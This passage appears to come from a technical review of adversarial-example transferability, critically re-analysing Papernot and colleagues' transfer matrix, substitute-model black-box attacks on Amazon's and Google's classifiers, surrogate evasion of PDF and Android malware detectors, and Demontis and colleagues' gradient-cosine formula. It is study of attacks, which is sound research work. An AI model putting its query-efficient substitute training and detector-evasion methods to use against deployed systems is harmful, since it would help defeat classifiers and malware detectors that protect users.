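| Linear SVM | Step along weights | 1.5 | 5 | 11.5% |
| Decision tree | Search for a neighbouring leaf | – | – | 1.05% |

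In the intra-technique experiment, Papernot and colleagues chose attack settings at which each source model misclassified nearly all of the adversarial examples crafted on it. In the cross-technique experiment, they chose settings that produced perturbations of similar L1 size, except for the decision tree, whose attack has no adjustable strength.

The percentages are probably shares of the largest possible L1 change, which is 784 for a 784-pixel image. Moving every pixel by 0.25 would give 25%, but most of an MNIST image is black background, and a black pixel cannot become darker. Clipping to the valid range would therefore remove roughly half the change, which fits the reported 11.5%. If so, the average L1 change was about 90 for most sources and about 8 for the tree.

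### Transfer within one technique

Each logistic regression model misclassified more than 94% of the adversarial examples made on any other, even though no two had a training image in common. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. General fragility is unlikely to explain these figures, since random noise at least as large as the adversarial perturbations caused only about 5% error on Szegedy and colleagues' sigmoid networks and 15.6% on their least regularised linear classifier.

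Examples transferred less well between SVMs, between trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the SVM's wide margin may protect it, and that trees and nearest neighbours may benefit from having no gradient.

The difference in perturbation size is a simpler explanation for the SVMs. The SVM examples were perturbed by only 1.5 in L2. In the cross-technique experiment, the logistic regression examples changed by 90 in L1 with no pixel moving more than 0.25, which implies an L2 size between about 3.2 and 4.7. The FGSM steps of 0.3 in the intra-technique experiment would have been somewhat longer. The logistic regression perturbations were therefore roughly three times as large as the SVM ones. Both kinds of model are linear, and a short step that just crosses one linear boundary can easily fail to cross another. The same problem affects the trees,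 because their attack also stops once it has changed the source model's prediction. It does not affect nearest neighbours, which received the same FGSM step as logistic regression and the networks.

### Transfer across techniques

Papernot and colleagues state these rates for the cross-technique experiment:

| Target | Examples from logistic regression | Range over sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 91.43% | – |
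| Decision tree | 87.42% | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Network | – | 0.82% to 38.27% |
| Ensemble | 44.14% | up to 44.14% |

"Transferability in Machine Learning" describes the decision tree as the most vulnerable target and the neural network as the most resilient, with nearest neighbours also resilient. Adversarial examples made on logistic regression transferred better than those made on the network to every target except networks, which is one reason the paper later uses logistic regression as a substitute when attacking Amazon's and Google's classifiers.

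The transfer from logistic regression to the SVM is the most secure of these results. General fragility is again a poor explanation, given Szegedy and colleagues' noise results. Errors on unaltered test images can't account for much of the transfer either. A logistic regression model that Amazon's service trained on the same digits misclassified 7.8% of those images, and a linear SVM should do about as well. There is also good reason to expect the transfer, because both models are linear and learned from the same 50,000 images, so their weights are likely to have the same sign on the pixels that matter most.

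The examples passed between SVMs had steps of 1.5, while those from logistic regression had steps two to three times as long. The SVMs in the first experiment also had a fifth as much training data. Because of these differences, the results don't show that an SVM is more vulnerable to examples from logistic regression than to examples from another SVM.

### Examples that did not fool their own source

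The highest rate for the network as a target, 38.27%, is almost certainly its white-box error. An attack computed on a model's own gradient should fool that model more often than one computed on another model, and Papernot and colleagues say that logistic regression, their best source elsewhere, did worse than the network here. If 38.27% is the white-box error, more than 60% of the network's adversarial examples failed to fool that same network.

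This low rate reflects a weak attack more than a robust network. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained 89.4% error on a maxout network with the same ε of 0.25. In the intra-technique experiment, Papernot and colleagues caused nearly all examples to be misclassified by using a slightly larger step on networks trained on less data. In the second experiment, they prioritized keeping the perturbation size equal over achieving equal success on the source models.

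The consequences are clearest for the tree. It misclassified at least 47.20% of the examples from every source, including the network. On the network's 10,000 examples, that is at least 4,720 errors, compared with 3,827 by the network itself. The tree must therefore have misclassified at least 893 images that the network still labeled correctly. Those images are not adversarial examples for the network, so the tree's errors on them cannot be a weakness that the two models share.

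The totals also don't show how many errors the network and the tree share. If the tree made 4,720 errors, these could include all 3,827 of the images that fooled the network or none of them, so the conditional transfer rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Papernot and colleagues must have counted all the examples, successful or not, because a conditional rate from a model to itself is always 100%, and the network's white-box figure is 38.27%. Their description of the measure nevertheless sounds like a conditional rate, since they call it the share of examples "produced to be misclassified" by one model that another misclassifies.

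The SVM examples have the opposite problem. A step of 1.5 fooled SVMs trained on 10,000 images nearly every time, so if the SVM trained on all the images was about as easy to fool, a step of 5 moved most examples far past its boundary. Equalising the L1 size therefore put some sources' examples deep inside the wrong class, while most of the network's examples stayed in the right one. The network might have been a better source than logistic regression if the two models had misclassified the same share of their own adversarial examples.

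The weakness of the attack also makes the network's apparent resilience as a target harder to interpret. A single step of 0.25 fooled the network in only 38.27% of cases, even when the step followed the network's own gradient. Its low error on other models' examples may therefore mean that it is hard to fool with any single step of this size, as well as that it relies on different patterns from those models. Dividing each error rate by 38.27% would help to separate these explanations, although it would not correct for the weakness of the attack.

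### Small changes from the tree

The tree's examples had only about one-eleventh the total (L1) change of the others. If a linear target's weights have an average size of m, an L1 change of 90 can move its score by about 90m when every pixel moves in the most damaging direction. A change of 8 can move the score by only about 8m if the altered pixels have typical weights. At that size, the tree's examples would probably transfer poorly to a linear model even if the tree had picked exactly the right pixels.

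L1 is also a poor guide to how much a digit has changed. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found an MNIST 7 and 9 that are 19.9 apart in L1, and a 4 and 9 that are 2.83 apart in L2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 farther, by 116 in L1 and 4.8 in L2, without making it a different digit. An L1 change of 20 in the right places can therefore turn one digit into another, while a change of 90 spread faintly over the whole image can leave the digit easy to read. The tree attack may also have altered some pixels by more than 0.25, which would make its perturbations the larger ones in L∞.

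The network's lowest misclassification rate, 0.82%, probably comes from the decision tree's examples. A convolutional network of this kind typically misclassifies about 1% of unaltered MNIST digits, so the figure is no evidence of transfer. It is also weak evidence that examples from trees cannot transfer, because the experiment never tried tree examples with perturbations as large as those from the other sources.

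### Fragility and the counting of errors

The tree's high error rates raise a different problem, because Papernot and colleagues did not test any model on random changes of the same size. A random change may cross one of a tree's single-pixel thresholds as easily as a calculated change. The 87.42% error rate shows that examples from logistic regression can badly damage a tree's accuracy, but not how much of the damage depends on the direction that logistic regression supplied. The missing control could matter a great deal, since random changes were nearly three-quarters as successful as the attack in Li's 2026 experiments on language models.

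It is also unclear whether Papernot and colleagues counted the adversarial examples that the target misclassified or those that changed its prediction. The two measures can differ by at most the target's error rate on clean inputs, which is negligible for the network but could be several percentage points for the linear models and the decision tree.

The tree attack helps show whether the matrix counts errors or changed answers. As printed, the algorithm searches for a new leaf only while the tree gives the correct label, so it does not alter an image that the tree already misclassifies. Such an image is an error but not a changed answer. The tree's entry for its own examples should therefore be about 100% if the matrix counts errors, and about the tree's clean accuracy if it counts changes. The top of the tree's range is 89.29%, close to the usual accuracy of a single tree on unaltered MNIST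 digits. If that figure is the tree's result on its own examples, the matrix probably counts changed answers and so is not inflated by errors on clean images.

### The ensemble's vote

Adversarial examples from logistic regression fooled an ensemble of five different techniques 44.14% of the time, even though an attacker would have to fool several of the techniques at once. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the individual voters, but the figure also reflects which mistakes those voters made.

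The SVM failed on 91.43% of these examples and the tree on 87.42%, so both failed on at least 78.85%. The ensemble failed on only 44.14%, so on at least 34.71% of the images its vote was correct even though the SVM and the tree were both wrong. Logistic regression was probably also wrong on nearly all of these images, because Goodfellow and colleagues measured 99.9% error for such a model at the same ε. When three of the five voters are wrong, the correct digit can win only if those three do not all choose the same wrong digit.

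On about a third of the images, therefore, at least one of these three models made a different mistake from the others. This fraction would shift by a few points if the matrix counts changed answers, but the conclusion would be the same. Much of the transfer from logistic regression moves an image out of its class, but not into the same new class for every model. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label would succeed less often than the 91.43% and 87.42% rates.

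### Later accounts and a partial repeat

Later summaries repeat the rates without most of these qualifications. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports that linear models, SVMs, trees and ensembles are more vulnerable than networks or nearest neighbours to adversarial examples made on a different kind of classifier. Serban and colleagues give a similar ranking but mention only networks as resilient. Both rankings match the published rates. Neither survey distinguishes between how easily a target is fooled in general and how far it shares weaknesses with the source.

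Oprea (2021), in *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, a set of university lecture slides, lists the use of a single dataset as a limitation. Oprea also states that adversarial examples do not transfer to decision trees, and suggests that trees have very different decision boundaries from the other models. The published rates contradict the claim about transfer, since the tree was the most vulnerable target. The suggestion about boundaries could still be right, because a model with unusual boundaries can fail often for other reasons.

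In 2018, Charles and colleagues repeated the comparison between networks and linear SVMs on MNIST, using equal perturbation budgets and a noise control. Their results support the earlier finding that networks resist adversarial examples from linear models, and show that the SVMs' fragility alone does not explain transfer from networks to SVMs.

Charles and colleagues suggest that adversarial directions transfer more readily to classifiers with simpler boundaries, and ask whether examples from higher-capacity models generally transfer to lower-capacity ones. But in their own experiment, the more complex model was not the better source for a simple target. In the 2016 matrix, logistic regression was also a better source than the network against the SVM, although the network was at a disadvantage because its attack was weak even against itself. Examples from a linear model can therefore transfer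 well to other linear models while rarely fooling a network.

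## Substitute models and the attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers

In the 2016 matrix, the source and target models were trained on the same images. An outside attacker rarely has the target's training data or weights, but can often query the target and train a substitute model on its outputs.

### Surrogates for malware detectors

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors represented each file as counts of about 100 keywords, which name the kinds of object inside it. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but couldn't remove any, because removing an object might corrupt the file. The targets were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and networks with one hidden layer, each trained on 500 files.

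One simulated attacker knew everything about the target classifier. Another knew only which features and type of classifier it used, so this attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate of the same type. The attacker with full knowledge got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM by adding five to ten keywords. Attacks through surrogates succeeded only slightly less often.

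The queries contributed little. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the surrogates on the files' true labels, because the targets had classified nearly all of those files correctly. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do with 100 files and knowledge of the features, but not how much the target's answers help. It also doesn't test transfer between different kinds of classifier.

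The networks seemed much harder to evade than the SVMs under the first version of the attack, because the gradient was almost zero far from a network's boundary and the search stalled after a few steps. A second version also pulled each file towards regions dense with legitimate files. It evaded the networks far more often, both when the attacker had full knowledge of the network and when the attacker used a surrogate.

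### Choosing queries from the substitute's gradient

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who had only about 100 images and knew only that the target was a neural network. The 2016 paper, though published earlier, builds on this method.

The attacker first queries the target for the labels of the starting images and trains a substitute on them. Each image x in the set then yields a new one:

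x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the label that the target gave x, F_c is the substitute's probability for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The attacker has the target label the new images, adds them to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each step moves an image in the direction to which the substitute's output is most sensitive, so the target's label can correct the substitute where a mistake matters most. Substitutes trained on random queries of Gaussian noise failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't look like digits.

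A positive λ raises the substitute's score for c and so moves the image further into its class, while a negative λ moves it towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues later reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range, where clipping cancels the change.

Since every round doubles the set, ten rounds from 100 images require 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 labels. To save queries, the 2016 version uses reservoir sampling, a method of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first three rounds double the set as before, to 800. Each later round then adds only 400 new images, made from 400 that the attacker draws at random:

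100 × 2³ + 400 × (10 − 3) = 3,600

That is about one twenty-eighth of the original number.

The first remote target was a network that MetaMind, a company selling deep learning as an online service, had trained on MNIST to 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, the attack produced a substitute with 81.20% accuracy, whose FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 caused 84.24% error on MetaMind's network. Starting from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, it produced a substitute with 67.00% accuracy, whose examples caused 78.72% error. At ε = 0.25 MetaMind's network labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s, and as ε grew it labelled most images 4 or 8.

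### How well substitutes matched five kinds of target

The 2016 paper trained substitutes for the five kinds of classifier in its transfer matrix. The table shows how often each substitute gave the same label as its target on the MNIST test images after nine rounds.

| Substitute | Network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
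| Network, alternating sign | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Network, alternating sign and reservoir sampling | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
| Logistic, alternating sign | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Logistic, alternating sign and reservoir sampling | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

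With both refinements, the network substitutes matched 77% to 83% of labels for every target except the tree. Papernot and colleagues state that these substitutes still beat the unrefined ones, which is true for three of the five targets, but the refined substitutes were 2.5 percentage points worse for the SVM and 14 points worse for the tree.

The tree was probably hard to copy because of its answers to the synthetic queries. A step of 0.1 in every pixel can cross many of the tree's thresholds at once, and the substitute may learn errors from the resulting labels that do not carry over to real digits. The tree's answers on ordinary digits can't be the main obstacle, since a single tree usually gets almost nine in ten MNIST digits right, and any substitute that read the digits correctly would agree with it about that often. The paper suggests that the tree was hard to copy because it has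 no gradient, but the nearest-neighbour classifier has none either, and the network substitute matched it 82.46% of the time.

SVM substitutes did worse still. They matched 79.80% of an SVM target's labels but only 11.98% of a network's and 11.97% of a logistic regression's, little better than guessing among ten digits. The cause is more likely to be how the method chose the queries or fitted the SVMs to them than a limit on what SVMs can represent. A linear SVM with one set of weights per digit can draw the same boundaries as logistic regression, and the logistic regression substitutes did not show this problem when matching the SVM target. Papernot and colleagues dropped SVM substitutes from the attacks that followed.

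### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API each took a file of MNIST training images, trained a classifier while giving the user few or no choices, and answered queries about new images. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for each service from 100 starting images, using only the labels it returned. They crafted 10,000 FGSM examples on each substitute with ε = 0.3 and measured the share that the service misclassified.

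| Labels used | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The paper presents these rates as a sign that machine learning in general is vulnerable to such attacks, whatever the model's structure. Two classifiers of digits are weak evidence for that, and at least one of them was a type of model that transferred examples fool easily. Papernot and colleagues found afterwards that Amazon's model was a multinomial logistic regression, which Amazon's AWS documentation confirms. The logistic substitute was therefore the same type of model as its target. It had an advantage of almost nine percentage points with 800 labels and none with 6,400, so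 using the same type of model seems to have reduced the number of queries needed without raising the final success rate.

The substitute may not have matched Amazon's model exactly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that Amazon's default settings sorted each numeric feature into intervals and gave each interval its own weight. Papernot and colleagues kept the default settings, so Amazon's score probably rose and fell in steps as a pixel brightened, while their substitute's score changed linearly.

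Google never disclosed its method. Its classifier's accuracy of 92% is typical of a linear classifier on raw MNIST pixels, and Papernot and colleagues suspected it was a shallow model. If they were right, neither attack tested transfer to a target much different from logistic regression.

Each service misclassified about 8% of unaltered images. Adversarial examples made using the logistic substitute and 800 labels raised that error rate by about 88 percentage points for Amazon and 81 for Google.

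The size of the perturbation matters more. Goodfellow and colleagues' white-box attack fooled a linear classifier almost every time at ε = 0.25, so a linear target can offer almost no resistance at 0.3. Networks are more sensitive to the choice of ε. For a locally trained network and a substitute with the same architecture, *Practical Black-Box Attacks* reports transfer of 22.35% at ε = 0.25, 75.74% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. Attacking either service at ε = 0.15, half the value used, would have been a better test of the substitutes' quality. As it is, all twelve rates lie between 84% and 98%, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether a gap of a few points is due to chance. On Google, for example, the logistic substitute did better with 2,000 labels than with 6,400.

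The experiments on the two services also did not include random noise as a control. However, random noise of similar size did far less harm to Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers, so most of the damage in these experiments probably came from the direction of the change.

Papernot and colleagues then added adversarial examples to Google's training data and trained a new model. Examples from a new network substitute fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. To test this defence more fully, they trained their own networks, generating fresh FGSM examples at every step. A network trained with ε = 0.15 misclassified only 10.12% of the examples crafted on its own gradient with ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those crafted on a substitute. The training had flattened the network's gradient near the data without removing the weakness, and the substitute still had a usable gradient.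 Transferred examples can therefore cause more errors than a single white-box FGSM step. A network trained with ε = 0.3 was more resistant, misclassifying 1.31% of the substitute's examples at ε = 0.3.

Nobody can repeat the Google experiment now, because Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates its service or accepts new users for it, and directs them instead to its successor, SageMaker AI.

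### Whether agreement on labels predicts transfer

The 2016 paper measures label agreement on five local targets and transfer on two remote ones, but never measures both on the same target. For instance, it does not report whether the decision tree would misclassify adversarial examples crafted on the substitute that matched only 48.62% of the tree's labels.

In principle, two classifiers can agree on every real input even if adversarial examples made for one don't transfer to the other. Suppose that two features always have the same value in real data, and that the classifiers apply the same rule, one to the first feature and the other to the second. An FGSM step computed on the first classifier changes only the first feature, so the second classifier's output stays the same.

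*Practical Black-Box Attacks* concludes that a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated, but they are in the paper's own results for nine substitute networks on MNIST. The conclusion rests on a traffic-sign test in which a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as two with 71.42%. On MNIST, the substitutes' accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and their transfer rate, at ε = 0.4, from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation calculated from these figures is 0.88, or 0.81 without the one substitute that shared the target's architecture.

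Most of that correlation comes from three networks without convolutional layers, which were less accurate than nearly all the others and whose adversarial examples transferred least, at 43% to 54%. Among the five networks that had convolutional layers but a different architecture from the target, transfer stayed between 61% and 66% and had no clear relation to accuracy. A substitute's architecture apparently affects both its accuracy and its transfer rate, so accuracy is a weaker guide to transfer than the correlation suggests.

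Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured agreement and transfer together. Their two targets were an ordinary convolutional network and a spiking network, in which some layers communicate by on-off pulses over ten time steps. The spiking network converts each pixel into pulses at random, with a probability equal to the pixel's brightness, so the same image can receive different labels on different queries. The substitute was always an ordinary network, trained with 102,400 queries chosen by a version of Papernot and colleagues' method that steps towards the boundary.

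In another experiment, the attacker makes five queries for each input and keeps the most common label. The results below are for MNIST, with adversarial examples made by an iterated form of FGSM at ε = 64/255 (about 0.25).

| Target | Agreement on test images | Target's label changed | Target gave the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one query per input | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
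| Spiking network, one query per input | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking network, majority of five | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

Taking the majority of five labels left agreement unchanged but increased targeted transfer sixfold. Moshruba and Parsa point out that some of the changed labels in the third column may be random, because the spiking network's output can change without any attack. Random changes seldom produce the label the attacker chose, so the last column is the more reliable measure of transfer.

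The choice of queries also affected transfer more than agreement. Across four ways of choosing queries, the substitutes' agreement with the spiking network on MNIST ranged only from 88.1% to 91.3%, while the share of adversarial examples that changed its label ranged from 24.5% to 69.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, substitutes agreed with the ordinary network on no more than 31% of test images, yet their adversarial examples changed its label 44% to 51% of the time. High agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that an attack will transfer, and attacks can transfer even when agreement is low.

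### Substitutes of a different kind from the target

With one query per input, targeted examples made with an ordinary substitute worked one-sixth as often on the spiking network as on the ordinary network. Labeling each input by majority vote over five queries closed that gap on MNIST, so the protection came mostly from the randomness of the spiking network's labels rather than from its spiking computation.

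Adversarial examples can even transfer better from a different kind of model than from one of the same kind. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests source models trained on true labels, without querying the target. One target is TabPFNv2, a network pretrained on artificial tables that classifies new rows using labelled examples supplied with them. Its recall on credit applications was 59.6%. Attacking it directly cut this to 9.2%, and examples from VIME, a more conventional network for tables, cut it to 9.9%. Examples from a second TabPFNv2, supplied with a fresh sample of the same credit data, cut it only to 32.6%. But on phishing addresses, VIME's examples lowered TabPFNv2's recall only from 97.0% to 90.0%, so the best source for one dataset may be a poor one for another.

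These results fit neither of the general claims in the literature about the substitute's architecture. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* says the architecture has a limited effect, although transfer in its own comparison ranged from 43% to 76%. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) says the choice of architecture "fundamentally determines" the potential for success. But in Li's tests on language models, the choice of source made almost no difference on average, though the targets were fragile, which may have hidden a difference.

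For decision trees, the information the target returns may matter more than the kind of substitute. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies services that return each label with a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered version of the input that gets a different label. Its algorithm uses these explanations to rebuild trees and forests trained on small tables of personal data. The copies give the same label as the original for every possible input, so any adversarial example crafted on a copy will transfer. The 48.62% match on MNIST came from one attack that used only labels, on inputs with 784 features, so it does not show that trees are impossible to copy.

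Amazon's service also returned a probability for each class, not just a label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* used these probabilities to make an exact copy of a logistic regression trained on 64-pixel digits, with the sorting into intervals switched off. This took 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 queries. The same formula gives 7,850 queries for MNIST's 784 pixels, almost ten times the 800 labels that Papernot and colleagues needed to cause 96.19% error with an inexact copy.

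## Gradient alignment in the 2019 comparison of surrogates and targets

Transfer depends on how two models respond to small changes in their inputs, which the input gradient measures. Agreement on labels shows only how the models treat ordinary inputs. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2019, Ambra Demontis and colleagues used the gradients of the source and target models to derive a formula for transfer, and tested it on linear models, kernel SVMs and neural networks.

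### The first-order formula

Let g be the target's input gradient at an unaltered input x, and ĝ the source's gradient at the same input. For a small change δ, the target's loss L changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

An attacker who can examine only the source chooses the δ that most increases the source's loss. Under an L2 budget, this means moving the full distance ε in the direction of ĝ:

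δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Substituting this δ into the first equation gives the rise in the target's loss, where θ is the angle between the two gradients:

ΔL ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

In a white-box attack, the source and target gradients are the same, so cos θ = 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box rise that a transferred example produces. The rise from a transferred example depends on the size of the target's gradient but not the source's.

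In an example with two input features, the target's gradient is (1.2, 0.9), with length 1.5, and the source's is (0, 2), with length 2. Their cosine is 0.6. With ε = 2, the transferred example raises the target's loss by 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, compared with 3.0 for a white-box attack. Demontis and colleagues use the loss −y·f(x), where f is the model's score and y is +1 or −1, so the label changes when the loss rises above zero. If the loss starts at −2, the white-box attack succeeds and the transferred example fails. If the two models swap roles, the cosine is still 0.6, but the new target has the larger gradient, so its loss rises by 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4. If its loss also starts at −2, its label changes. Transfer can therefore succeed in one direction and fail in the other, even though the angle between the gradients is the same.

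The formula is exact for a linear target as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range. A transferred example with budget ε then has the same effect as a white-box attack with budget ε cos θ.

The cosine gives the exact fraction only for L2 budgets. Under an L∞ budget, the best first-order change depends only on the signs of the entries in ĝ, as in FGSM. Under an L1 budget, it spends the whole budget on the coordinate where ĝ is largest in absolute value.

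A third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss, does not appear in the formula. It is the variance of the source's loss at a fixed input when the source is retrained on different samples of the same size:

V(x, y) = E[L²] − (E[L])²

Here E denotes the average over training sets. An attacker searches for a peak in the source model's loss. If the peaks move whenever the training set changes, the target model's loss may not have a peak where the attacker found one.

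Gradient size and variance depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights and bias by ten makes its gradient ten times as long and its variance a hundred times as large, without changing its labels or boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise comparing these two quantities only between models trained with the same algorithm, but the cosine can also be compared across algorithms.

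### The test on handwritten 8s and 9s

The main experiment used only the 8s and 9s in MNIST, so every classifier had two classes. In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the sources on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test digits without querying the targets. The attack, a form of PGD with an L2 budget, pushed each digit as far as it could within that budget, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' attack stopped at the source's decision boundary.

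The comparison used ten source models, made by training each of five learners with weak and with strong regularisation. One learner, the ridge classifier, is a linear model that fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Stronger regularisation means a smaller C for the SVMs and logistic regression, and a larger α for the ridge classifier.

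| Learner | Weak / strong setting | White-box error at ε = 1 | Average error caused on targets at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 / 0.01 | 96% / 19% | 22% / 69% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 / 1 | 89% / 60% | 31% / 51% |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 / 10 | 100% / 83% | 21% / 43% |
| RBF SVM | C = 100 / 1 | 17% / 10% | 57% / 68% |
| Neural network | weight decay 0 / 0.01 | 31% / 21% | 56% / 66% |

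The last column gives raw transfer rates, averaged over two random forests and separately trained targets of the same five kinds. No target misclassified more than 3% of the unaltered digits, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors.

Stronger regularisation made every learner harder to fool and a better source of transferable adversarial examples. But the SVM's two regularisation settings differ by a factor of 10,000, while logistic regression's differ by only ten. The strongly regularised SVM may therefore have been a better source than the strongly regularised logistic model because of its heavier regularisation, not because it was an SVM.

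### How regularisation changes the direction of transfer

The next table shows transfer between classical models and networks in both directions at ε = 2. The source models learned from all 5,900 of their digits. Where the table gives two cosines, they differ because each direction compares models trained on different samples.

| Classical model | Network | Classical model fools network | Network fools classical model | Cosine |
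|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weak | Strong | 18% | 77% | 0.39–0.41 |
| Logistic regression, strong | Strong | 35% | 77% | 0.58 |
| Linear SVM, weak | Weak | 12% | 65% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Linear SVM, strong | Weak | 68% | 49% | 0.67–0.68 |
| Linear SVM, strong | Strong | 59% | 63% | 0.79–0.81 |
| RBF SVM, strong | Strong | 60% | 47% | 0.78–0.79 |

In the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Charles and colleagues, examples transferred more readily from networks to linear models than from linear models to networks. The weakly regularised linear models here show the same pattern. But the strongly regularised SVM fooled the unregularised network more often than the network fooled it, and the SVM and the regularised network fooled each other at nearly equal rates. Which direction of transfer is stronger thus depends heavily on regularisation as well as on the kind of model.

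The formula explains the gap between 18% and 77% in the first row. The cosine is about 0.4 in both directions, but the logistic model is more vulnerable than the network. At ε = 1, a white-box attack caused 89% error on the logistic model and 21% on the network. The transferred examples caused 22% and 6% error, respectively, so transfer was about equally strong in both directions as a fraction of the white-box error (0.25 and 0.29).

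At ε = 2, the same calculation gives 0.77 for the logistic target and 0.25 for the network. The white-box error on the logistic model had already reached 100%, while the error from transferred examples was still rising. Dividing by white-box error is therefore informative only when that error is well below 100%.

Regularisation also affects how closely two models of the same kind agree. The gradients of two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different samples of digits had a cosine of 0.14, not far above the 0.04 or so typical of two random directions in 784 dimensions. For two strongly regularised SVMs, the cosine was 0.88. Because the cosine ignores the scale of the scores, it shows more clearly than the loss variance how much a weakly regularised model depends on its training sample.

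Changing the kind of model often altered the gradients no more than changing the training sample did. The cosine similarity between the gradients of two unregularised networks was 0.65, slightly less than the 0.67 to 0.68 between those of such a network and the strongly regularised linear SVM.

Demontis and colleagues also trained the sources on a fifth of their digits. Some sources improved. At ε = 2, the average error caused by the weakly regularised SVM rose from 22% to 41%, and that caused by the weakly regularised logistic model rose from 31% to 51%. This is probably because C multiplies the summed loss over the training digits, so using fewer digits at the same C gives the penalty on large weights more influence and regularises the model more strongly. Most of the other sources did equally well or slightly worse with less data.

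### How well the cosine predicts transfer

To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues divided each target's error on transferred examples by its white-box error at ε = 1. This ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosine across the hundred pairs of source and target. Each source and each target appears in ten pairs, so the pairs provide weaker evidence than a hundred independent comparisons would. The ratio also measures error, whereas the formula predicts the rise in loss.

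The published figures allow a more direct check. If the cosine is 0.5, a transferred example with ε = 2 should do as much damage as a white-box attack with ε = 1. Seven pairs have cosines between 0.49 and 0.51:

| Source | Target | Cosine | Target's white-box error, ε = 1 | Transfer error, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, strong | Ridge, strong | 0.50 | 83% | 87% |
| Logistic, strong | Logistic, strong | 0.51 | 60% | 64% |
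| RBF SVM, weak | Logistic, strong | 0.50 | 60% | 65% |
| Network, weak | Logistic, strong | 0.51 | 60% | 66% |
| Ridge, strong | Linear SVM, strong | 0.49 | 19% | 23% |
| Logistic, strong | RBF SVM, weak | 0.49 | 17% | 25% |
| Logistic, strong | Network, weak | 0.51 | 31% | 43% |

For the five linear targets, the white-box error is within 4 to 6 percentage points of the transfer error. At the same gradient cosine, transfer rates range from 23% to 87%, mostly because some targets are more vulnerable than others. The prediction is too low by 8 points for the RBF SVM and 12 for the neural network, as one might expect when the target's loss is curved.

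### Android malware

The second test used Drebin, a collection of Android apps described by features that are present or absent, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses. Demontis and colleagues kept 5,000 features and let the attacker add up to 30 to a malicious app but remove none, because removing a feature might break the app. They counted how many of 1,000 malicious apps each detector accepted, with each detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps by mistake.

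Adversarial examples transferred well to the weakly regularised ridge classifier only from sources whose gradients resembled its own. The classifier missed 8% of the malware before the attack and all of it under a white-box attack that added ten features. Examples from the SVMs, logistic models and networks, whose gradients had cosines of 0.03 to 0.18 with the target's, evaded it 10% to 19% of the time. Examples from ridge sources, with cosines of 0.51 and 0.53, evaded it 80% and 68% of the time.

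With five added features, the correlation across all pairs between the cosine and the ratio of transferred to white-box evasion was 0.69. Some pairs fit this trend poorly. Examples from the weakly regularised ridge classifier evaded the weakly regularised linear SVM 38% of the time, against 13% before the attack, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients was only 0.04. One likely reason is that the attack's L1 budget makes the outcome depend on the few features the attacker adds, whereas the cosine compares the gradients over all 5,000.

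### Large budgets

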